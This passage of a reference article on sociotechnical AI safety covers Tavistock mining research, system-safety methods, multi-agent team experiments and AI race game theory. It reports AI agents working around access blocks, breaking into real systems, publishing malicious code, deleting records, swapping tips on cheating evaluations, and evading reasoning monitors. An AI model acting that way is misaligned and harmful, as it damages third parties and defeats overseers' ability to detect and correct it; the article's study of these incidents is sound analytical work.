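# Sociotechnical AI safety: governance, incentives and the gap between research and policy

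## What does "sociotechnical" mean in AI safety?

Sociotechnical AI safety is an approach to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies a model together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine how it behaves in use. All of these make up a sociotechnical system. Some facts about safety are model properties, which stay the same whoever runs the trained model, such as how often it refuses to help with a weapon. Whether anyone measures the refusals before release, and whether a bad result delays the release, depends on the company and the pressures it works under.

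### The coal mines

The word "sociotechnical" comes from British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body, was looking for ways to raise industrial productivity without spending heavily on equipment. Coal was the country's chief source of power, and the government had recently nationalised the mines. Eric Trist, a founding member of the institute, recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity was failing to keep pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent.

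In mechanised mines, a large crew worked a "longwall", a single long coal face. Each man had one task, and supervisors coordinated the work. Trist's colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found small groups working differently on a new seam, the Haighmoor. They swapped jobs and shifts and largely ran their own affairs, as miners had done before the machines came. Output was high and accidents were few. Trist concluded that engineers had been designing whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require and ignoring the harm to the people in it. He proposed treating a workplace as a "socio-technical system" whose results depend on how well the people and the equipment fit each other.

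One unusual seam is weak evidence, but a closer test followed in Durham. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed one team, rotated through the tasks and split a single pay note equally.

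| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Output as share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20% | 8.2% |
| Face time spent outside the main tasks | 32% | under 1% |

On the conventional longwall, a quarter of all working time at the coal face went on work that one group had made for another. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal behind for the fillers, who shovelled it out on a later shift. Nobody objected, because the pit paid for the extra work.

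The comparison covers only one face of each kind, and Trist and colleagues claimed to have established the direction of the effect, but perhaps not its size. They had to adjust the output figures for differences in the coal and the haulage. Pay differed as well as the organisation of work, so the result cannot separate the effect of shared wages from that of shared work. They also compared two composite teams under the same pay agreement, one of which rotated its men more freely. That team extracted 2 to 3 per cent more of the available coal, month after month. The gap is small, but the organisation of these two teams also differed much less than that of the two faces in the first comparison.

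### What the word claims

*A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, by Chen and Metcalf, defines the sociotechnical perspective as viewing society and technology as one coherent system, so that neither alone explains how a technology turns out. This is a stronger claim than the common view that each affects the other. The Durham study illustrates it, since results differed widely between the two faces even though the machinery was much the same.

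The term developed in two research traditions. Management researchers took it from Tavistock, usually with a hyphen, and used it to design workplaces and information systems that suit each other. Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how social life shapes science and engineering, adopted it a little later and mostly dropped the hyphen. One of them, Wiebe Bijker, studied why some early bicycle designs survived and others died out, and attributed this partly to disputes over whether women should travel freely.

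Chen and Metcalf present sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis. Someone still has to check that the code works, but the developer is responsible for what happens once people use the product, as well as for its condition at release.

### How the idea reached AI safety

One route ran through safety engineering. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) traces the field's formal methods back to the 1940s and to their use in military technology and the Apollo moon programme. One of these methods, fault tree analysis, works backwards from an accident to the component failures that could produce it. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different account of accidents, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, or STAMP. It treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from the interaction of people, machines and surroundings, so a system can fail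 even when every component works as designed. An analyst using STAMP first identifies the losses to avoid, then models the layers of control over the system, including management and regulators as well as the machine.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied seven of Leveson's lessons about software-controlled systems to AI. It defines a sociotechnical AI system as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) made a similar critique of the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risk, but welcomed the report's acknowledgement of system-safety methods. How much these methods will help is unsettled. Engineers have used STAMP in several safety-critical industries, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which favours the approach, lists its usefulness for AI among the open questions.

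The other route was through science and technology studies. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) started from a premise the field had held for four decades, that every technological system is political, and concluded that a system cannot be safe for everyone it affects without public deliberation and channels for dissent. This work focused on who had a say in what counts as safe, rather than on the missing controls that concerned the engineers.

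The two lines reached a wider audience in July 2023, when the journal *Science* published "AI safety on whose terms?" by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from a research institute, summarises the case that the prevailing technical agenda cannot settle what accountability companies owe or how to govern a technology that may transform society. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the aim as placing the risks of AI within the broader systems of which it is part. The *Science* article's strongest claim, which Chen and Metcalf quote, is that only a sociotechnical approach "can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI". This goes further than the older evidence,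 because the mining studies support the view that good equipment is not enough but do not show how much of any given danger better equipment could remove.

### Two communities, two meanings of safety

By then, two separate research communities were studying "current and potential dangers". AI ethics studies harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions about credit or policing. AI safety, in the narrower sense that refers to a community, studies what very capable systems might do, up to causing human extinction.

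Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that outstrip human control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this worry into five engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated goal without doing what its designers wanted. To this community, a system is safe if it stays under control and does what its designers intend, however capable it becomes. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, and in that field a system is safe if it does not harm or unfairly burden the people it affects. Roytburg and Miller describe the contrast as one between control and justice. A hiring program can be under control and still be unjust, for example if it does exactly what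 its owner asked but turns away women because earlier managers did.

Critics of AI safety argue that speculation about future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Critics of AI ethics reply that calls for justice or inclusivity often give engineers nothing specific to build. Both complaints could be true, and neither shows that the risks the other side worries about are unreal.

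Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between them. The study sorted papers by keyword, however, and 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so individual researchers cross over more often than the collaboration figure suggests.

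*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety on how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. The model scored 95.4 per cent of them low on both counts, which the study labels "disengagement". That label is harsher than the scores justify, because a paper on the inner circuits of a neural network would fall in this group even though it has little reason to discuss fairness in lending. Only 32 papers, most of them from AI ethics, set out to reject the other field's framing, while 59 tried to join the two. The scoring is also rough, since the researchers' own ratings of a sample at first matched the model's only loosely. The study's finding of shared concerns is at least as useful. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, unreliable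 benchmarks and weak governance, although AI ethics tends to treat governance as a way to assign liability and AI safety as a way to keep systems reliable.

Lazar helped to convene a workshop at Stanford in November 2023 to bring the two groups together. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a talk there by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, that turned a standard argument from technical AI safety into an argument for inclusion. Suppose someone cares about several independent features of the world but can tell a machine to maximise only some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang proved that, under mild assumptions, a machine that optimises the measured features hard enough will make the unmeasured ones worse, until the outcome is arbitrarily bad by that person's own standards. If each feature instead stands for what a different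 person cares about, the same proof implies that anyone whose concerns the designers leave out will end up worse off, rather than just missing a share of the benefits. Members of the audience pointed out that the proof assumes the features are independent, whereas in real systems they are often correlated.

The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same overlap in aims.

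### A word with loose edges

As the term spread, its meaning became looser. Chen and Metcalf found that some official documents use "sociotechnical" without defining it, and that some company laboratories apply it to a wide range of work. In their more cynical reading, some technologists use the word to set aside social problems they regard as someone else's job, which reverses its meaning.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) measures how often papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, are vague about their goal. The review began with 37,260 entries from the main archive of research on language and computing, published from 2022 to August 2025. Software filters and then human readers narrowed these to 497 papers on alignment. The readers judged 206 to be purely technical and 291 to have a social side, and the review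 analysed the 281 of those 291 that dealt only with text. The most frequent label for what a paper was trying to align a model towards was "underspecified", with 69 papers, ahead of "safety" with 62. The readers worked from titles and abstracts, so some of those 69 papers may state their goal more clearly in the full text.

A search of the archive for the stem "sociotech" found it in no titles and only four abstracts, though such a search can miss the hyphenated spelling. So the label on those 291 papers came mostly from the reviewers. They also define the word differently from Tavistock. They mean the social desirability of a model's behaviour, which researchers can study without looking at any company, market or law. This reference uses the older, wider sense, which includes those surroundings.

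### Terms for the surroundings

Two terms from economics describe how incentives go wrong. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the person who chose the action. The cuttermen created one when they left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if everyone held back, but each gains by not holding back. Two AI companies have this problem if both would prefer to spend three more months on testing, but each expects to lose customers if it alone waits.

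A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards it applies in response. For example, a company might promise to test every new model for skill at designing biological weapons and to restrict access to any model that shows it. An independent evaluator is an outside person or organization that tests a company's models or checks its safety claims, such as a university team that tries to break a model's safeguards and publishes what it finds.

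### From research to practice, and from research to law

Research uptake is the use of a finding in a decision by a company, a legislator or an official. It can fail at two points, and the mines are an early example of failure at one of them, between research and what organisations do. In 1958 the Tavistock team sent its Durham results to the National Coal Board. By Trist's account, the board did not dispute them, but it would not risk disrupting its plans to close uneconomic pits and keep the union behind full mechanisation. The Durham miners' union passed the report to its national executive, and the institute never heard back. Trist, who was hardly a neutral witness, judged the effect of the decade's studies on industrial practice "negligible". Years earlier, a regional board had shut down the Haighmoor research because it feared the power that self-governing groups would gain.

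The other gap lies between research and law. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* found Leveson's lessons missing from both policy proposals and the technical literature, so both gaps affected the same body of knowledge. Different people decide in each case. A manager can adopt a new test next week if the budget and release date allow, and can drop it just as quickly. A legislator has to win a majority and write the finding into law as a duty that an inspector can check and a court can enforce.

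## Which safety questions cannot be answered by studying the model alone?

One way to sort safety questions is to keep a model's weights fixed, change the setting it is used in, and see whether the risk changes. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are the same whether a hospital or a fraudster runs it. The setting is everything else, including the model's instructions and tools, the other agents it works with, the people monitoring it and the rules they follow. If the risk changes with the setting, studying the model alone cannot answer the question.

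This test is useful for five kinds of question: who can stop a system once it is in use, who bears the harm, whom the operator must inform when something goes wrong, what happens when many people and AI agents interact, and whose values the system serves. The test can also be reversed by keeping the arrangement and changing the model. Both versions can show a change in risk, because risk can depend on the combination of model and arrangement.

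### The argument that safety is not a model property

In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the field is wrong to look for safety in the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that appears to come from a bank or an employer. The text of such an email can be identical to that of an honest one. The link it contains and the sender's purpose make it criminal, and the model that drafts the text has access to neither. A model that refuses every such request will turn away marketing departments, and one that accepts will help some criminals. More training cannot fix this, because the request does not contain the information that separates the two cases.

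Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at points where the context is visible. An email provider, for example, can check where a link leads. They compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can misuse.

In a related argument about accidents, *Unsafe at any AUC* says that good results on tests of bias, robustness or alignment are necessary but do not establish safety on their own.

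The phishing argument is sound for harms that depend on information the model doesn't have. It is weaker for outputs that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as working instructions for making a nerve agent, because training the model to refuse those requests does some good wherever it runs. The argument also assumes that the model answers a request and stops. An AI agent, which takes actions over many steps, can gather a good deal of context itself.

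### One agent or nine

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) provides the cleanest use of the fixed-weights test. It compares a single agent with a team of nine doing the same job on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message each other.

In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. The safety goal therefore required treating at least 27 patients,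 and treating only 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment thus measured which goal the agents gave up. A second job, a news recommender, combined a limit on misinformation with a target for views, although the most popular articles were mostly false.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. They scored safety as the share of sepsis cases caught or, for the recommender, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

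| Anthropic model | Team's shortfall on sepsis (percentage points) | Team's shortfall on news (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |

Each comparison used the same weights, so the shortfall came from the arrangement. Its size also depended on the model, since the same reorganisation produced a shortfall of 59 points in one model and almost none in another. Mythos Preview had the largest shortfall on one job and the smallest on the other, so an operator could not have predicted how it would behave in a team from how it behaved on its own, or even from how it behaved in a different team.

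Srinivasan and colleagues favour an explanation called diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams typically did less of all three. Across the five models, a lone agent scored 24 points higher than a team on sepsis, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for these behaviours. The coding agents were not obviously misbehaving, because developers train agents to stay within their instructions and each coding agent's instructions covered one module.

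Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and peer review among the agents, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification from the project manager raised it by 15, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since they tested the whole program no more often than before. Combining the two raised it by 32 and was the most reliable remedy.

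There is good evidence here that arrangement can change the outcome, but the evidence on why is weaker. The model that read the transcripts was also one of Anthropic's, and it had access to each run's outcome. On the news job, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the shortfall for only one model, Opus 4.7. On the third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most of the others. All five models came from one company, and the researchers had chosen jobs on which earlier work had already found a gap.

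Agents can also interact without anyone putting them in a team. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had turned a public wiki into a message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in the company's evaluations. Agents had earlier used a file-sharing service in a similar way before attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent working alone could not have swapped tips, but without a comparison run in which the agents had no access to the wiki, it is hard to say how much of the cheating depended on it.

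### Who hears about a failure, and when

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database records that the agent worked around repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. The dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch and OpenAI's own account.

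| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the responsible agency |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
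| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

An Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 July, but most other accounts date it to June.

Nothing after the first line of this sequence depends on the model's weights. The same agent could have done the same thing in June, and the government could have known within days if OpenAI had been watching the run and known whom to call. The delay mattered because the agent had found a real flaw in the portal, which the agency could not repair until it knew about it.

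Albanese, the prime minister, complained that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. But most of the problem was detection. Roughly 58 of the 84 days between the break-in and the email passed before OpenAI noticed anything, so a duty to report promptly after discovery would have removed at most about a third of the delay. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) described the breach as the latest of several such incidents that the company had not known about for months. The government was also partly at fault, as emails and texts revealed further delays on its side, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

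OpenAI had already conceded a wider gap in a statement about the wiki incident, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It said there was not yet a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and that it had historically treated the subject as a matter for research publications. A system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, is a reasonable place to publish how often the model misbehaves in tests, but it is of little use to an agency whose server is open to attack.

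### Who can stop a system, and who bears the harm

Anthropic's models broke into outside systems too. The company disclosed three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), then added a fourth and reassessed the others in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a fictional target. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope, and the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

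Claude Mythos 5 published a package of malicious code on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

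That last failure raises a question about arrangement, because an agent can quit only if someone has given it a way to. Whether anyone else can stop it also depends on the arrangement. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the Opus 4.6 incident took place in January but came to light only in August. When Anthropic later checked its defences against the incidents, it found that its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, and that the filters on another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. With those defences in place, the same weights would probably have done much less damage. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards did worse, missing the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

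OpenAI had a similar problem with the attack on Hugging Face. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

The owners of the fifteen systems and the company that lost records had no part in Anthropic's test, so for them the incident was an externality. The law determines whether they can recover their costs. Someone inside the system can also be blamed despite having little control over it. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes the Uber test car that struck and killed a cyclist in 2018. The automated system had failed to recognise the cyclist, but prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help. The paper borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame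 as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

### Failures that follow the model

The objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some dangerous tendencies belong to the model itself, wherever it runs. Of the three cases, Anthropic's second look at its own incidents is the best evidence for this.

In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models had repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation and it took those statements at face value. By September it had withdrawn that interpretation and judged the conduct misaligned, citing biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning meant that a model interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness meant that it kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

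The change of view rested partly on resampling, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, edited the evidence it saw, and checked whether its actions changed. Clearer signs that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the task history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7 was easier to redirect, and attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

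Anthropic also ran the reverse test, keeping the setup fixed and changing the model. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The difference therefore came from the weights. The figures may not carry over to real systems, though, because the replica was a simulation and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that it was one.

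Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model still took unauthorised actions. This kind of behaviour therefore does not require an accidental connection.

The incidents were caused by both the setup of the exercises and the behaviour of the models. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also holds that its models should behave acceptably when other defences fail, and that these did not. Removing either cause would have helped, so neither can be singled out as the real one.

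This narrows Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, but much of it still holds. In their phishing example, the model lacks the relevant facts. Mythos 5 had plenty of relevant facts but misread them, and researchers can study how a model weighs evidence by examining the model. But this tendency did not appear in every setting, and Anthropic considers it unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

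The company was judging its own product, but the July verdict, which mostly blamed a partner's configuration, would have been more convenient for it. It has since signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

The fixed-weights test is limited here because the weights depend on how the model was trained. Anthropic found no single origin for the biased reasoning, but found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it. Its checks before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no solution within its scope. Staff chose what to train on and what to test, so part of what looks like a property of the model results from the company's earlier decisions.

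### Whose values a system serves

*Unsafe at any AUC* describes a program that American health providers used to select patients for extra care. The program used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black Americans spend far less on care than white Americans with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this problem. The harm came from treating an estimate of cost as a measure of need. A finance department could have used the same predictions to plan a budget without denying anybody treatment.

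Other disputes about values would remain even if the model were perfect. Inspecting the sepsis program cannot show how much a hospital should spend to catch one more case. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* notes that formal methods for combining preferences, such as voting rules, cannot determine who has a say, how to measure what those people want, or how to weigh one person against another. Models pick up values in training, and replacing one model with another could change which interests a system favours, but comparing the two models cannot settle which interests it should favour.

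The usual answer is to ask the people affected, but this works unevenly. *Unsafe at any AUC* reports that Wikipedia's volunteers fixed many errors in a system called ORES because they could audit trial versions, adjust settings and relabel the training data. It also cites a study of the American AI industry, which found that consultation mostly starts late, gathers concerns that matter commercially, and rarely reaches affected people who aren't users.

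### What aviation, nuclear power and finance had already learned

Engineers in older industries have met most of these problems before. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody explained the differences to the pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. The subsystem's safety record in the tanker did not carry over to the airliner, and a company takes the same risk when it relies on tests of a model in one setting to justify its use in another.

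*Unsafe at any AUC* draws six "unlearned lessons" from such disasters. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, constantly rush, suppress bad news, assume that a system is safe if its parts are safe, and push responsibility down to operators or users.

Chernobyl illustrates two of these questions. Soviet leaders wanted nuclear plants built quickly, and the industry ignored design flaws as a result. On the night of the accident, a safety test started many hours late because nearby factories needed power to meet end-of-quarter quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the danger the delay had created. The operators later insisted they had followed procedure, and investigators found no specific part that had failed.

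A stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The warning came in time, but the bank responded only by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors ran.

The paper's remedies mostly concern authority. Appointing an official critic does little if colleagues treat the criticism as a formality, and the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold lacked the power to stop it. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment had that power over the code, while reviewers who could only request changes made little reliable difference. The paper also points to a practice that large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on how much failure they will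 tolerate, and once a service exceeds the limit, they hold back new features. They can override the rule, but doing so burdens them with a written review.

These lessons come from studying past disasters. Many organisations rush and dislike bad news without causing a disaster, and the paper has no comparison group from which to estimate how much each habit raises the risk. It also rejects worries about hypothetical future AI as a distraction from real systems. The 2026 incidents make it harder to separate hypothetical risks from real ones, since agents breaking out of their tests sounded hypothetical not long ago.

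### Fifteen research proposals

The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which came mainly from discussions at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, sorts fifteen proposals into three groups. Under the fixed-weights test, only one of them is mainly a question about models.

| Group | Proposal | Could studying models settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Combine many people's preferences into goals for AI systems | No |
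| Governance | Design clear rules on legal liability | No |
| Governance | Test which forms of public deliberation produce lasting agreement | No |
| Governance | Design democratic decision-making that crosses borders | No |
| Governance | Require feedback from diverse groups before deployment | No |
| Governance | Find out what support whistleblowers need | No |
| Governance | Design systems that people can review part by part | Partly |
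| Understanding AI | Make models' behaviour and outputs easier to interpret | Partly |
| Understanding AI | Study accidents in their full context | Partly |
| Understanding AI | Improve public understanding of AI | No |
| Understanding AI | Develop better evaluations | Partly |
| Understanding AI | Evaluate reward models, which score a model's answers during training | Mostly |
| Social impacts | Track the effects of AI in social media and chatbots | No |
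| Social impacts | Build tools that reduce polarisation | Partly |
| Social impacts | Keep AI's influence on people beneficial, or at least not manipulative | Partly |

Even interpretability is only partly a question about models. An explanation of how a model works is useful if it helps a person predict or correct what the model does, and that depends on the person's knowledge and purposes as well as on the model.

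None of the fifteen questions is fully answered, and the governance proposals need the most work. Australia's inquiry into the Medicare breach has to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges at all. Companies have paid for citizens' assemblies, but the agenda describes giving them real power over decisions as the most important remaining step. It calls for trials of cross-border decision-making in the real world as well as in simulation, and it leaves open whether a legal defence fund, security advice or new statutory protection would help whistleblowers most. The agenda also left out proposals that did not involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured, though these may be the most direct ways to change the arrangement around a model.

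Research on accidents has advanced further. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sets out what an investigator would need to know, including which tools an agent had and what its written reasoning shows. In one of its examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer altered the system until the machine no longer worked. Anthropic's September assessment used evidence of both tool access and written reasoning, and the company published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. METR has wider access, including to other transcripts and to Anthropic's staff, under an initial eight-week agreement that can be extended only if both sides consent.

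## Why might a company underinvest in safety when its own staff see the risk?

Monitors, longer tests and outside evaluators cost money and take time, and a developer's managers decide how much of each to spend. They can spend too little even when they know about the danger. When Anthropic filed for an initial public offering in October 2026, it had to list the risks to its business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which it said was a concern even "within our organization". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent.

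Anthropic is still building stronger models. Its managers may believe that the benefits justify the risk, or that the world is safer with a careful company among the leading developers. A less flattering, economic explanation is that the people who choose how careful to be would bear only a small part of the harm, and that a careful company may lose to a careless one. These incentives can lead a company to underinvest in safety even if no one there is ignorant or reckless.

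### One chance in a million

David Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to fellow researchers, imagined a system that would earn its maker a billion dollars and had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,300, so the maker would earn about $120,000 per expected death.

US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule justifies its cost. At $10 million each, 8,300 deaths come to $83 billion, or 83 times the maker's gain. Each person at the company also runs a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which is worth $10 at the same rate. For a company of 5,000 people, that totals $50,000, against a billion dollars in revenue. Even if every employee understood the odds, the company would still gain by releasing the system. The rest of the $83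 billion is an externality, because it falls on people outside the company.

This estimate is rough. It leaves out the benefits to users, and release could pass the test if the system were worth more than $82 billion to them. It also leaves out future generations, whose inclusion would strengthen the case against release. Regulators calculated their figure for small, separate risks such as road accidents, and nobody has shown that it applies to extinction. But the gap between the public and private costs is so wide that none of these corrections would close it.

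Although a single release of this kind adds little danger, a thousand of them would carry a risk of about one in a thousand. Krueger wanted to say he would refuse, but because the risk adds up, he was more interested in what would happen once many people could make the same bet.

Courts normally deal with externalities by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. This works badly for very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the company for writing little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus to cover them. Securities law, though, required Anthropic to disclose only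 the risks to investors.

Krueger added that the temptation to release a risky system is greatest at a middling level of safety, which he called the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to release a system that mostly fails to follow instructions. Once it follows them well enough to be useful, the reward for releasing it is large, even though its makers still do not know how it works or whether they can trust it.

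### The two-company game

Krueger's example involves only one company. Competition creates a separate problem, even when the companies bear the harm themselves. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to test carefully or rush. The numbers below list A's result first and represent everything each company cares about, including its share of any damage.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
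| A is careful | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A rushes | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 8 by being careful and 10 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by being careful and 4 by rushing. A does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B, so both rush and get 4 each when they could have had 8. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither company can do better by changing its own choice alone. It is also the simplest form of the collective action problem. A memo from the safety team warning that rushing is dangerous would not change the outcome, because the numbers already include the danger.

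Rushing is worth 2 more than care whatever the other company does, so any penalty above 2, from a regulator or from departing customers, makes care the better choice. Greater fear of an accident can also help. If it cuts the value of rushing alone from 10 to 7, each company will prefer care as long as it expects care from the other. But a company that knows the risk will still rush if it doesn't trust the other to take care, because rushing is then worth 4 and care only 2.

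Repeated competition can also lead companies to keep taking care. Suppose the companies face the same choice with every new model, and each threatens to rush forever if the other rushes once. A company then gets 8 every round if it keeps taking care, or 10 now and 4 in every later round if it rushes. Taking care is the better choice if the company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. That threshold is low, but the threat works only if each company can see what the other did and neither expects a last round. A company that believes the next model will settle the contest has no reason to fear retaliation in later rounds.

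Anthropic's position resembles that of a company in this game. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the company would slow its most advanced work only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Anthropic had earlier dropped a commitment to pause, and its chief executive has joined the 2026 calls for a coordinated slowdown. Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, which many people in the field most want to slow down.

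### A race between many teams

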